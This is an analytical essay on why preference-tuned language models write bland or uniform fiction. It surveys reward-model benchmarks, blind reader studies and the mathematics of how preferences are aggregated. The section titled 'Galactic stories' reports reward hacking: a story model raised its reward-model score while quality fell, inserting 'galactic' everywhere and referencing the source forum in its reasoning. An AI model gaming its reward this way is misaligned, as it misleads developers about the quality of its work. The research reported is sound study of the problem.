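*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in genres from poetry and fantasy to advertising and meeting minutes. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or obvious departures from the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original and publishable and 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair went into the benchmark only if at least two of its three annotators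 agreed on which text was better, by at least a point, and the texts didn't differ too much in length.

Four standard reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models asked which text was better did about as well, at 53.9%.

A third kind of model writes out its reasoning before judging. One of the three models of this kind scored 81.8% on the English pairs, which Ying and colleagues give as the accuracy of the whole kind. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Reasoning did not help the general-purpose judges. OpenAI's o3, for example, got 48.1% of the English pairs right.

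There are reasons to treat the 52.7% with some care. One of the four standard models, Nvidia's AceMath, scores solutions to mathematics problems, so its failure with poems is no surprise. AceMath and a much larger model also have identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The best of the four reached 62.6% in English, and the model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes reached 78% on stories. A scoring model can match readers' judgments of fiction fairly well if its developers train it on fiction, but developers of general chatbots mostly train theirs on other things.

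Poor accuracy doesn't show what the scores reward instead. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for specific errors by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They counted an answer as vague if it touched on many points but committed to little. For each feature, they compared the scores of four reward models with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs of answers.

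The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half of the time. Across the five features, people mildly disliked having more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models favored it (+0.36).

Some of this came from the training data. When only one of two answers had a list, the people whose choices trained these models picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that became a strong one in the reward models. The prompts were questions, such as what exercise does for health, not requests for stories. Still, a score that rewards vagueness could plausibly lead to bland prose even when readers agree with one another.

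### Galactic stories

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a reward going wrong in fiction writing. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the work. The team tuned a language model on 12,414 story prompts, using the story reward model trained on the Reddit votes as the only reward. The score kept rising during training, but on a separate creative-writing benchmark, marked out of 100 by another language model, the stories peaked at 58.9 and dropped to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and the model mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, in 59% of its private reasoning, up from 1%.

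In a second run, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read samples of the stories every five steps, look for flaws in those with higher scores, and write a penalty for each flaw. It wrote 15 penalties for creative writing, which show what the score was encouraging. In some stories the stakes grew until a sheep was holding a continent together. Characters lectured one another on philosophy, or exchanged lines that sounded deep but contradicted themselves. Stories ran past 2,000 words and then added several epilogues.

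Much of this is far from inoffensive. Many readers would intensely dislike a cosmic sheep, for example. A few of the penalties do describe a kind of blandness, in which villains abandon their views after one short speech or a final twist reveals that the hero's terrible deed secretly saved lives. These remove conflict that might have divided readers. But a faulty reward seems to push writing toward whatever the fault favors, which may be bombast as easily as mildness, so this account explains sameness much better than it explains caution.

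A single language model scored the stories, with no human readers, so the decline is only a drop in that model's scores. The decline also came late, after the benchmark and reward model scores had risen together. A developer who stopped at the benchmark's peak would have avoided the worst of it.

### What the averaging side can reply

A defender of the averaging account can accept nearly all of these findings but dispute what they mean, starting with the 52.7% score. Many pairs in WritingPreferenceBench contain an original text and a competent but predictable one. If the people whose choices trained the reward models were split over originality, their choices would have canceled out, and the models would have given originality a weight of about zero and picked the original text about half the time. A score near 50% on these pairs is therefore consistent with both averaging and a broken reward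 model.

The benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations. It includes only pairs on which trained annotators mostly agreed, and the scoring guide told them to put originality first. The people whose choices trained the reward models had different instructions and may have had different tastes, so someone would have to examine their individual choices. If most of them preferred the original texts and the reward model didn't reflect that, the fault lies in the reward model. If they split evenly, the reward model worked as intended and the averaging caused the problem.

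Typicality bias also fits the averaging account better than its proponents suggest. In the two-feature example, cancellation left only smoothness, which is close to the high base-model probability that Zhang and colleagues measured. They estimated α from pooled ratings. Each rater might care far more about humor, cruelty or long sentences than about familiarity, but if raters' tastes in those things point in opposite directions, the pooled data will show only a mild shared liking for the familiar. On this view, cancellation leaves compromise works and polarizing ones with equal average ratings, and typicality bias then favors the compromise works.

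That defense has a drawback. If a shared taste for the familiar decides which work wins, a reward model trained on a single typical reader might also favor familiar work, though less strongly, because that reader's own enthusiasms would still count. Neither the estimate of α nor the reward-model tests can show how much weaker the preference would be, because none of them tracks individual readers.

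The reply is weakest where a model's output narrows for reasons unrelated to preferences. Tulu's poems became much less diverse during imitation training, and some models couldn't choose evenly among arbitrary options. Neither case involved conflicting reader preferences that could be averaged. However, these findings are about variety, and a model can lose variety without becoming bland.

### Choices made on purpose

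Developers may intend some of the mildness. Lambert, who has worked on training language models, gives several reasons for flat prose in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects. One is that style competes with other goals. Developers tune the same model to be helpful, clear and honest, and good style tends to get lower priority because it is harder to measure than any of these. Lambert thinks no company would give up ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose.

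Developers also train models not to take sides on sensitive topics and to avoid strong opinions in general, whereas Lambert thinks the best writing openly has a view. A model trained this way could write cautious fiction even if its reward model had learned from one reader with daring taste.

Companies often pay the people who produce training data by the item, so each minute spent on a rich or difficult text costs the worker money. Good writing often takes longer to read, so a worker in a hurry has reason to prefer easier text. This would strengthen typicality bias in all workers alike. According to Lambert, most users are also in a hurry and want to get the information and move on. For many tasks, literary prose would make the answer worse.

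AI companies have little commercial reason to change any of this. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which by most reports was only lightly tuned and wrote slightly better prose. OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and expensive to run.

This list is the judgment of someone who has done the work, but it includes no measurements of how much each cause contributes. It also only partly supports the rival account, because one item, that companies optimize for "the average user" and so suppress quirks, restates the averaging account. Neutrality training also stems from disagreement among readers, since a company has little reason to keep its model from taking sides unless its customers disagree. In that case, disagreement makes the writing milder through a company decision, which a better way of combining ratings wouldn't change.

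## The case for work that most readers like

In both accounts, mild writing is a fault that training introduced. A developer could answer that a story most people enjoy is a success, especially when the reader's taste is unknown.

### Writing for a stranger

Suppose a user types only "write me a short story" and is equally likely to be any of the ten readers from the first example. The lighthouse story is sure to get a 6, while the shipwreck story has an even chance of getting a 9 or a 2, for an expected rating of 5.5. A work's average rating over all readers is also its expected rating from one reader picked at random, so a developer who knows nothing about the user should choose the work with the highest average.

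The average is also impartial, because it counts a professor of literature the same as someone who reads one book a year. One test of a rule's fairness is whether people would accept it before learning which reader they were going to be. Someone who might turn out to be any of the ten, and who wanted the best expected rating, would pick the lighthouse story. A cautious person might pick it even if the disappointed readers gave the shipwreck story a 4, raising its average to 6.5, because nobody rates the lighthouse story below 6.

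There is some reason to be cautious with a default answer, because it reaches everyone who makes the request. People who buy a novel narrated by a rope have usually seen the cover and read a page or two, so most of those who would hate it don't buy it. As a default, the shipwreck story would disappoint half of the people who got it, perhaps including a parent who wanted something to read at bedtime. A reader who wants something stranger can ask for it.

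But the impartiality argument supports the mean reward, and the mean doesn't always favor the compromise. In the earlier example of four works and two camps, the polarizing works A and B each averaged 7 and the compromise M averaged 6, yet training on comparisons ranked M first. People who didn't know which camp they would belong to should want A or B. A defender of comparisons could reply that one person's 9 may be another person's 7, and that giving everyone one vote per comparison stops people who exaggerate from outweighing everyone else. Equal votes are also impartial in a sense, but counting them doesn't account for how strongly each reader feels.

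Treating readers equally also doesn't require giving them all the same story. A model that wrote A half the time and B the other half would favor neither camp, and each reader would rate its stories 7 on average. Most requests also reveal something about the reader's taste, and a request for a ghost story in the manner of Kafka reveals a good deal. The case for a compromise is therefore strongest when the request reveals little about the reader's taste and each polarizing work appeals only to a minority.

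### Blind tests

In several experiments, readers who didn't know who had written each piece preferred chatbots' writing to human work.

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, took ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash-fiction competition. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o reduce each story to a premise, then write a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In one of the originals, a man named Tom drinks on a park bench, hiding the bottle whenever joggers pass. Later in the story, he is drunk in a playground, screaming a child's name. In GPT-4o's version, a man named Sam sits in the dark holding a whiskey bottle and a dead girl's stuffed lion, and in the end he feels a little resolve to change in her memory. The researchers showed such pairs to 101 people recruited online and asked which story they enjoyed more. GPT-4o's stories received 67% of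 the 505 votes.

In a larger study, *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each reader that the author was a human or an AI, sometimes falsely, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to the Italian newspaper Il Foglio in *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Another 905 people each read one human story and one AI story and tried to pick out the human one. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another, when guessing would give 50%.

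Il Foglio also quotes Cameron Jones, a psychologist who was not involved in the study. Jones compares the models to an average, inoffensive, accommodating person who can appeal to nearly anyone. This is close to the averaging account, but here it explains why the stories did well.

Porter and Machery compared poems by the much older ChatGPT-3.5 with poems by Shakespeare, Dickinson, Plath and others in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. They judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the poet's own. In the second, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who were told nothing about the author rated the AI poems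 more favorably than the human ones, according to Nature Asia. Participants in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* also liked AI-generated pictures more than the human-made ones that the researchers had selected.

Some comparisons don't favor AI. Appel, Malecki and colleagues compared 100 human stories with 100 from ChatGPT, using 380 readers. They found no difference in how entertaining the stories were, but the AI stories absorbed readers less. Sears and Weisberg had more than four times as many readers but only three stories of each kind, so one unusually dull human story could have changed their result considerably. The number of stories matters at least as much as the number of readers for a claim about AI fiction in general.

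None of these results shows that the AI stories were compromise works, either. In the kitsch study, a third of the votes went to the human story, but the votes don't show how many readers loved it. If the prize-winning stories were polarizing and GPT-4o's were mild, the averaging account would predict roughly a two-to-one majority for the mild ones. The same figure can therefore be used as evidence that tuning pleases most people and as an example of what it neglects.

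### A specialist's complaint

If most readers enjoy this writing, it may be mostly specialists who call it bland. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts prefer the AI poems because they are simpler, and mistake the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Davis (2024) gives the opposite verdict in the title of *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Trained and general readers often judge creative work differently, and a developer with more than a billion potential users might reasonably side with general readers.

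Klinge and colleagues studied one such complaint, that a work is kitsch. *Kitsch* is a dismissive word for things like garden gnomes and sentimental music, which aim at wide appeal rather than artistic value. They took three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch presents a subject that reliably stirs emotions most people share, such as love or nostalgia. It presents the subject competently and conventionally, so that people recognize it without effort. It adds nothing to what they already associate with that subject.

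In a pilot with 60 people, 50.7% of votes called the AI story the kitschier of the two, which looks like no effect at all. But the participants had also written down what they meant by "kitsch", and they meant quite different things. So in the main study, the one with 101 people, the researchers offered four definitions and asked each participant to choose one and apply it. The table gives the share of votes that called the AI story kitschier under each definition. It also gives the probability that a participant enjoyed the AI story more, depending on which story they had called kitschier. (These probabilities come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and between story pairs.)

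| Chosen meaning of "kitsch" | AI story called kitschier | AI story enjoyed more, if human story called kitschier | AI story enjoyed more, if AI story called kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to read and understand | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who took kitsch to mean easy reading usually found the AI story kitschier, and those who did were more likely to enjoy it. Among people who took kitsch to mean bad art, this relationship was strongly reversed, partly because that definition included stories that are "not enjoyable". Enjoyment hardly depended on the definition, and the AI story received between about 60% and 72% of the votes in every group.

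A critic and an ordinary reader could thus both notice the ease and familiar sentiment of a story and disagree only about whether these are faults. Klinge and colleagues object that enjoyment and artistic value are different things, and that fiction which never disturbs anyone, or never resists a quick interpretation, lacks what separates art from entertainment. They therefore warn against judging AI art by asking people which version they like better. A defender of the popular story can accept the distinction and still say that the user asked for a story to enjoy. The two sides would then disagree about what the default is for, which more votes won't resolve.

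They attribute the kitsch partly to the base model's tendency toward conventional form and partly to preference tuning. Their experiment used only one tuned model, so it can't show how much each contributed.

There are signs that the complaint isn't confined to specialists, and also that expertise gives less protection than specialists might hope. The third of votes that went to the human stories came from people recruited online, whom the researchers had not selected for literary training. On the other hand, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence put eight very short stories on a blog for readers to rate, some by AI and some by award-winning authors, and the readers preferred the AI ones, as PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports. Lawrence's test was informal, but people who visit a fantasy writer's blog presumably know the genre. In the Villanova study, readers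 who claimed expertise in fiction were no better than others at spotting the human author. (Failing to identify an author doesn't make someone a poor judge of a story, of course.)

Ordinary readers value more than ease of reading. *Parallelisms and deviations* compared poems with proverbs and humorous couplets. Readers rated the poems highest for aesthetic qualities, even though the poems were the hardest to understand and the proverbs the easiest.

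### Pleasing stories that resemble one another

Another reply concerns what happens when there are thousands of stories, even if each one pleases its reader. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, another third could request one three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Then 600 other people each rated six stories without knowing that some writers had been offered help.

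Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness here meant how well the story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book. Evaluators also found these stories more enjoyable and less boring. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a test of creativity, which asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. The highest scorers did about as well without help.

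To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser turned each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from GPT-4 and by 0.72 when they could get five. Scores for the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The aided stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided ones. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the tool but stories as a whole become less varied.

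Evaluators rated the aided stories as more novel, even though the stories were more alike. Both findings can be true because each evaluator read only six stories.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of many studies, found that people and generative AI perform about equally well on creative tasks, on average, but that people who work with AI produce a less diverse set of ideas. Much of this research is about people using AI for ideas, so it doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed to the lower diversity. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people wrote every story themselves, and their stories would probably have become somewhat more alike even if the shared opening ideas had come from a book of prompts.

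The four works from the earlier example show why the loss matters to readers. Someone who gets two stories like M will rate the better one 6. Someone who gets A and B will rate one of them 10, whichever camp they belong to. A and B remain the better pair even if their admirers rate them 7 instead of 10. Each then has a mean of 5.5, so M is the better choice for a reader who gets a single story, but a reader who gets both A and B still finds one they rate 7 and can abandon the other after a paragraph. Averaging the ratings of single stories misses this advantage because it treats each work as the only one a reader will see.

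A defender can reply that sameness and mildness are separate problems, so a developer could increase variety without making any story divisive. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly argues that the loss of diversity depends on how people and AI share the work, and that better arrangements could avoid it. But the reader who wants A needs some stories that other people would dislike, so variety among stories that nobody minds would not help.

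### The limits of one blind reading

Chatbot users nearly always know that a machine wrote the story, and blind tests hide this from readers. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which telling readers about AI involvement lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, even when the text was identical. Changing the story's perspective or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty. In the Villanova study, AI stories gained about 3% when readers believed that a human had written them. The effect may not be universal, since *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between short stories labeled as human, labeled as AI and left unlabeled, and the unlabeled ones had the lowest average. If the penalty is real, it is about as large as the lead that AI stories had in the Villanova ratings, so a preference found in blind tests might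 largely disappear in ordinary use.

People may also like a story and forget it within days, or enjoy the first story about a grieving father who resolves to change and groan at the tenth. A rating taken right after one short reading doesn't capture either effect. These stories are similar enough that readers may well tire of them, though familiarity can also make people like things more. Preferences may also vary with mood. Klinge and colleagues cite a theory, by Ortlieb and a colleague, that people want kitsch more when they feel vulnerable and demanding art more when they feel secure. If so, the same person could sincerely prefer Sam's story one week and Tom's another.

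Some evidence goes a little beyond immediate ratings. Doshi and Hauser asked evaluators whether a story had changed what they expected of future stories. Stories written with access to five AI ideas scored higher than unaided ones. That counts against the view that such stories leave no impression, although the evaluators answered right after reading. Johnson (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 650 people said they preferred human authorship, yet spent the same amount of time and money on a ChatGPT story whether it was labeled as written by an AI or by a human. This shows that a label need not change behavior, but not that anyone wanted to read a second story.

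Sales data suggest the opposite. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions research by Tuhin Chakrabarty on more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies than books by human authors. Buyers pay before they read the book, so low sales may reflect a poor cover, little marketing or an author without a following. A better measure of attachment would be whether people who finish one of these books buy the author's next.

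## Whether the arithmetic favors the middle

An average does not penalize disagreement, though people who overstate the averaging account sometimes say it does. A story that four readers all rate 6 has the same average as one that two of them rate 9 and two rate 3. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every reader with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both have the same mean reward. Nash welfare, which multiplies readers' values together instead of adding them, would favor the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

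On average ratings, then, a polarizing work loses to a compromise only if the dislike outweighs the love. Suppose a share q of readers are fans who value the polarizing work at F, the others value it at D, and everyone values the compromise at C. The polarizing work has the higher mean when

q(F − C) > (1 − q)(C − D)

The left side is what the fans gain from having the polarizing work instead of the compromise, and the right side is what everyone else loses. In the first example, each fan of the shipwreck story gained 3 points over the lighthouse story and each detractor lost 4. There were five of each, so the lighthouse story won. Under the formula, either the gains or the losses can be larger, depending on how quickly a reader's liking falls as a story moves away from that reader's taste.

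### How liking falls with distance

Imagine ghost stories on a line, from gentle and consoling at −1 to terrifying at +1, with a mildly spooky story at 0. Half of the readers want the gentle kind and half want the terrifying kind. A reader whose taste is at c values a story at position x at −|x − c|^p, so a perfect match is worth zero and everything else is worth less. For any story between the two camps, the mean reward is

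−½(1 + x)^p − ½(1 − x)^p

This equals −1 at the middle, whatever p is, and −½ · 2^p, or −2^(p−1), at either end. The middle therefore scores higher than the ends when p is above 1 and lower when p is below 1. When p is exactly 1, the two terms add up to −1 for every x, so all stories between the camps get the same score.

| p | Cost of the first unit of distance | Cost of the second unit | Mean reward at the middle | Mean reward at either end |
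|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.71 |

When p is 2, readers forgive small departures from their taste but resent large ones. A horror fan finds the mildly spooky story a bit tame but can't stand the gentle one, and the mildly spooky story is the best single choice for the whole group. When p is 0.5, the mildly spooky story already disappoints the horror fan about 70% as much as the gentle one would, so making it gentler hardly matters. The middle is then the worst compromise because it disappoints both camps. Comedy may often work this way, since a joke that is half as funny tends to get much less than half the laugh.

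The earlier example of strangeness and smoothness ended in a tie because readers' liking rose or fell in a straight line, which corresponds to p = 1. The tie also requires camps of equal size. If 60% of readers want terror, the best story is fully terrifying when p is 1 or below. When p is 2, the best story moves only to 0.2, slightly on the frightening side of the middle.

Election theorists face a similar choice of curve. Most models assume that voters mind each further step away from their own position more than the last, as with p above 1. Kamada and Kojima (2014), in *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, suggest that the opposite assumption, that each step matters less than the last, may suit moral or religious issues better. In their model of two candidates and a polarized electorate, the candidates converge unless this effect is strong enough.

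The ghost-story model helps the ends partly by assuming that nobody's favorite story is in the middle. If more than about 23% of readers instead prefer mildly spooky stories, and the rest split evenly between the ends, then the middle beats the ends when p is 0.5.

The other assumption is that stories differ in only one way. Suppose they also differ in two more traits, such as plainness of style and how much the ending resolves, and readers split evenly and independently on each. Suppose too that liking falls with the straight-line distance between a story and a reader's taste in all three traits. A story in the middle on every trait is √3, or 1.73, away from everyone. A story that matches one side's taste on each trait suits one reader in eight perfectly but is at least 2 away from all the others. With p at 0.5, the middle story has a mean of −1.32 and the other has −1.39, so the middle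 story rates higher, even though it would rate lower if stories differed in only one of these traits. This effect disappears if tastes go together, because the three traits then behave like one, as when horror fans also like ornate prose and open endings.

### When two camps are too far apart

A bell curve may describe liking better than a power of distance. Liking changes little near a reader's favorite, drops steeply further away, and then levels off, since a story that someone already dislikes can't get much worse. In this model, a reader with taste c values a story at exp(−(x − c)²/(2s²)), where s is now the width of the curve, the distance at which liking has fallen to 61% of its peak.

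The mean reward for two equal camps is then the average of two bell curves. With the camps at −1 and +1, this average peaks in the middle if s is at least 1, that is, if the camps are no more than 2s apart. If they are further apart, the middle becomes a dip between two peaks. *How flat is a normal mixture on top?* (2022) illustrates the borderline case with human height. Men average about 70 inches and women about 64, with a standard deviation of about 3 inches each, so the curves are about two standard deviations apart and their combination has a broad, flat top.

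| Width of liking, s | Distance between camps | Mean reward at the middle | Mean reward at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1s | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2s | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 4s | 0.14 | 0.50 |

For a story, the question is roughly whether the camps' ranges of enjoyment overlap. If people who want terror and people who want comfort can both enjoy a mildly spooky tale, that tale has the highest mean. Between readers of police procedurals and readers of experimental prose poems there may be no such tale, and a hybrid would please hardly anyone. The mean then favors writing for one camp or the other. (Just past the threshold, the best story leans only partway toward one camp.)

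An experimenter could measure how ratings fall as a story moves away from a reader's favorite level of fright by writing the same ghost story at five evenly spaced levels and having each reader rate all five. If ratings fall by more with each step, averaging probably favors the middle. If most of the drop comes at the first step, averaging works against the middle for that trait, contrary to the averaging account. The answer may well differ between fright, humor and difficulty.

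### The top of the rating scale

Even when fans love a work enough, a rating scale may not let them show it. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, fans give a polarizing work 5, everyone else gives it 1, and all readers give a compromise work 3.5. The two works tie when

5q + 1(1 − q) = 3.5

so the polarizing work needs fans to make up 62.5% of the readers. Against a compromise rated 4 it would need 75%, and against one rated 3 it would need 50%. A work rated 3.5 has 1.5 points of room above it and 2.5 points below, so each detractor can pull the rival's average down further than each fan can push it up.

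If the fans would have given the work 8 on a longer scale, only 36% of readers would need to be fans for it to tie with the compromise. If the fans' 5 is accurate but the detractors would have given −2, the work would need 79% on the longer scale, compared with 62.5% on the limited one. A limited scale therefore hurts a polarizing work only when, in total, it takes more points from fans' ratings than it adds to detractors' ratings. If 60% of readers would have given the work 8 and the rest −2, its average would be 4, but the limited scale reduces it to 3.4 and the compromise wins. Training on ratings keeps this limit, because the model learns only from the numbers readers were able to give.

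### When comparisons agree with the mean

Comparisons have no top rating. They rank works by Borda score, which doesn't favor the middle on the ghost-story line. Suppose each reader always picks the story closer to their own taste. For any two stories between the camps, one camp picks the first and the other picks the second. Every story therefore wins half of its comparisons, for a Borda score of 0.5, whatever the value of p. The compromise led in the earlier four-work example because the pool included a work that both camps ranked below it. An and Du suggest that the structure of the training loss, and not only deliberate safety tuning, may partly explain why some models feel like "the safe average." With two equal camps and consistent readers, disagreement along a single line isn't enough for the loss to have that effect.

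Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons rank works by their means under a fairly strict condition. The differences between the value each reader places on a work and the work's mean must be independent from one work to the next and follow the same distribution for every work. (The shape of that distribution must also meet a mild condition.) Two polarizing works that divide readers equally might meet the condition, but a polarizing work and a compromise cannot, since the shipwreck story's differences are 3.5 and −3.5 and the lighthouse story's are all zero. The proof therefore doesn't cover the pairs that matter to the averaging account.

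Majority support doesn't guarantee a work the highest Borda score. When one camp made up 60% of readers in the four-work example, A had the highest mean and won every majority contest, but M had the higher Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores can reverse the order of the means even when, for every pair in the pool, most readers choose the work with the higher mean.

The examples so far assume that readers always pick the work they value more. Real readers are less consistent, but they waver more when the difference is small, so their inconsistency carries some information about the strength of their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reader who prefers the shipwreck story by four points picks it 98% of the time, while a reader who prefers the lighthouse story by one point picks it 73% of the time. If 30% of readers are the first kind and 70% are the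 second, the shipwreck story has the higher mean, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points, but wins only 48% of the comparisons. A four-point preference raises the chance of choosing a story only about twice as far above 50% as a one-point preference does. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons can reliably identify the higher mean only if the chance of choosing a work rises linearly with the difference in value, but the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the difference grows.

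Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar practical example. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most of the customers come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, even though a few customers badly need it.

### How much value comparisons can lose

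In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible damage as *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest mean reward any method could have achieved to the mean reward of what training produces. A distortion of 2 means that readers may get half the value they could have had.

In their analysis each reader values each work between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in value multiplied by a number k. (They call it β, which here already stands for the weight of the KL penalty.) A larger k makes readers more consistent. If each reader judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

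(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited readers. This limit is close to 1 when k is small and close to k/2 when k is large. The more reliably readers pick the work they prefer, the less their choices reveal about how much they prefer it.

The proof uses a population in which a small minority loves one work and nobody else cares much. With k at 10, let about 5% of readers value that work at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95% value it at 0 and every other work at 0.01. Every work then wins half of its comparisons against every other, so the choices don't distinguish the minority's favorite from the rest. Yet its mean value is 0.048, five times that of any other work. A developer who picks a work on this evidence will almost certainly miss the favorite if the pool is large. The work is closer to a niche favorite than to a polarizing one, since most readers are only slightly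 worse off with it.

Standard training on comparisons can do worse than the limit because it follows the Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound on its distortion equal to the square of the expression above. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved an upper bound of twice the expression. The newer bound is much tighter for consistent readers, but the older one is tighter when k is below about 3.8.

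| k | Chance of picking a work valued at 1 over one valued at 0 | Limit for any method | Borda, squared bound | Borda, 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The 2026 bound also covers the Copeland rule, which applies when developers keep only the majority's choice, so neither way of collecting labels has a clear advantage in the worst case. Rewarding passion directly is no safer. Alipour and Goyal show that picking a random reader's favorite, which gives every devoted fan a chance, can do worse than the best choice by a factor that grows with the number of works in the pool.

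These bounds leave out the limit on how far tuning may move the model from its base. When Gölz and colleagues add that limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with k, and the error in their example goes against the averaging account. The example has three works. Nearly all readers value the first at 1, the second at 1/k and the third at 0, while a tiny minority values only the third. The first work fills almost the whole comparison pool, but the base model hardly ever writes it, so tuning can choose only between the other two.

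The second and third works both lose nearly every comparison with the first, so the minority's few votes can decide which of them loses less often. With k at 10, three devoted readers in 10,000 are enough to give the third work a higher score than the second, although the second's mean is more than 300 times as high. Here comparisons overrate a cult favorite and underrate a work that nearly everyone mildly likes. The example needs an extreme mismatch between the comparison pool and what the base model writes, which developers who compare a model's own outputs would usually avoid. Still, it shows that comparisons can lose a great deal of value without making the output bland.

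Gölz and colleagues find that a different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, meets the limit in the table exactly, with or without the restriction on tuning. It searches for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, without scoring individual works.

### Measuring how strongly readers feel

The limit for any method applies when each reader judges one pair once. Developers can learn more from the same readers by asking them to judge the pair again. A reader with a four-point preference will pick the same story almost every time, while one with a one-point preference will switch in about a quarter of the repeats.

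Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats it takes to rank options by their true means. The strength of a preference, in Bradley–Terry points, can be written as an endless sum. If P is the probability that the reader picks the first story, the strength is

(P − (1 − P)) + (P² − (1 − P)²)/2 + (P³ − (1 − P)³)/3 + …

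With k comparisons per reader, it is possible to estimate the first k terms. In the example with 30% devoted readers, the first term is 0.96 for the four-point preference and 0.46 for the one-point preference, so averaging puts the lighthouse story ahead. The first five terms sum to 2.18 and 0.93, which puts the shipwreck story very slightly ahead. Because the missing terms shrink quickly, the number of comparisons needed per reader grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two means. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

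A more obvious method is to estimate each reader's strength of preference, cut off any estimate above the largest possible value, and average the results. This does much worse because it can only underestimate the strongest preferences, and correcting for that may take a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ².

Repeated votes from the same person on the same pair are hard to get. Aiyer and Shao cite a public collection in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes on chatbot responses, an average of fewer than three each, on different prompts. Their analysis also treats each repeat as an independent choice. Someone who compares the same two stories five times will remember the earlier answers and probably repeat them, which makes a weak preference look strong.

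Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists apply to choices between two options. In this model, a person's leaning wanders at random but drifts toward the preferred option at a rate v, which represents how much more the person values it. The person chooses when the leaning reaches a boundary at b or −b. The probability of choosing the preferred option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again, and the average decision time is (b/v) · tanh(bv). With b at 1, a reader with a four-point preference decides in about half the time that a reader with a one-point preference takes.

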